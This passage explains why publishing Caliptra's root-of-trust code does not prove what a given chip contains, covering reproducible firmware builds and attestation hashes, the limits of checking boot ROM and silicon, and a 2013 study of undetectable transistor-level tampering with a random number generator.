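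Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, one of the most widely used open-source encryption libraries, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Few people have the skills to review a boot ROM, and most of them work for companies that make chips.

### From open code to a finished chip

A customer who has read all of Caliptra's code still needs evidence that a particular chip contains it. For firmware that can change, this is possible if anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the same file each time. The customer then checks that

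H(*firmware compiled from the published source*) = *hash in the attestation report*.

This gives the customer a reference measurement that doesn't come from the vendor, which isn't possible with Nvidia's closed firmware. But the boot ROM and circuits produce the report, and the customer can't check them in the same way. A chip built to deceive could contain a different ROM and still report the expected hash.

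Before Caliptra's published circuit design becomes silicon, the chip company connects it to the company's own circuits, chooses settings, adds debugging features and sends a layout to a factory. A mistake in those connections could give another processor access to Caliptra's secrets, even if the published design is correct.

Deliberate changes to a chip can be hard to detect. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a factory could alter the electrical properties of a few transistors in a random number generator based on Intel's design. The change added no wiring or transistors, so the chip would look normal under an ordinary optical microscope. The generator would still pass its built-in tests, but an attacker could guess the keys made from its output.

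A buyer of thousands of accelerators could pay a laboratory to open a few and compare them with the layout. This would destroy the samples and require the chip company to share the layout. It would also give little evidence of whether a single chip among the unopened ones had been altered.
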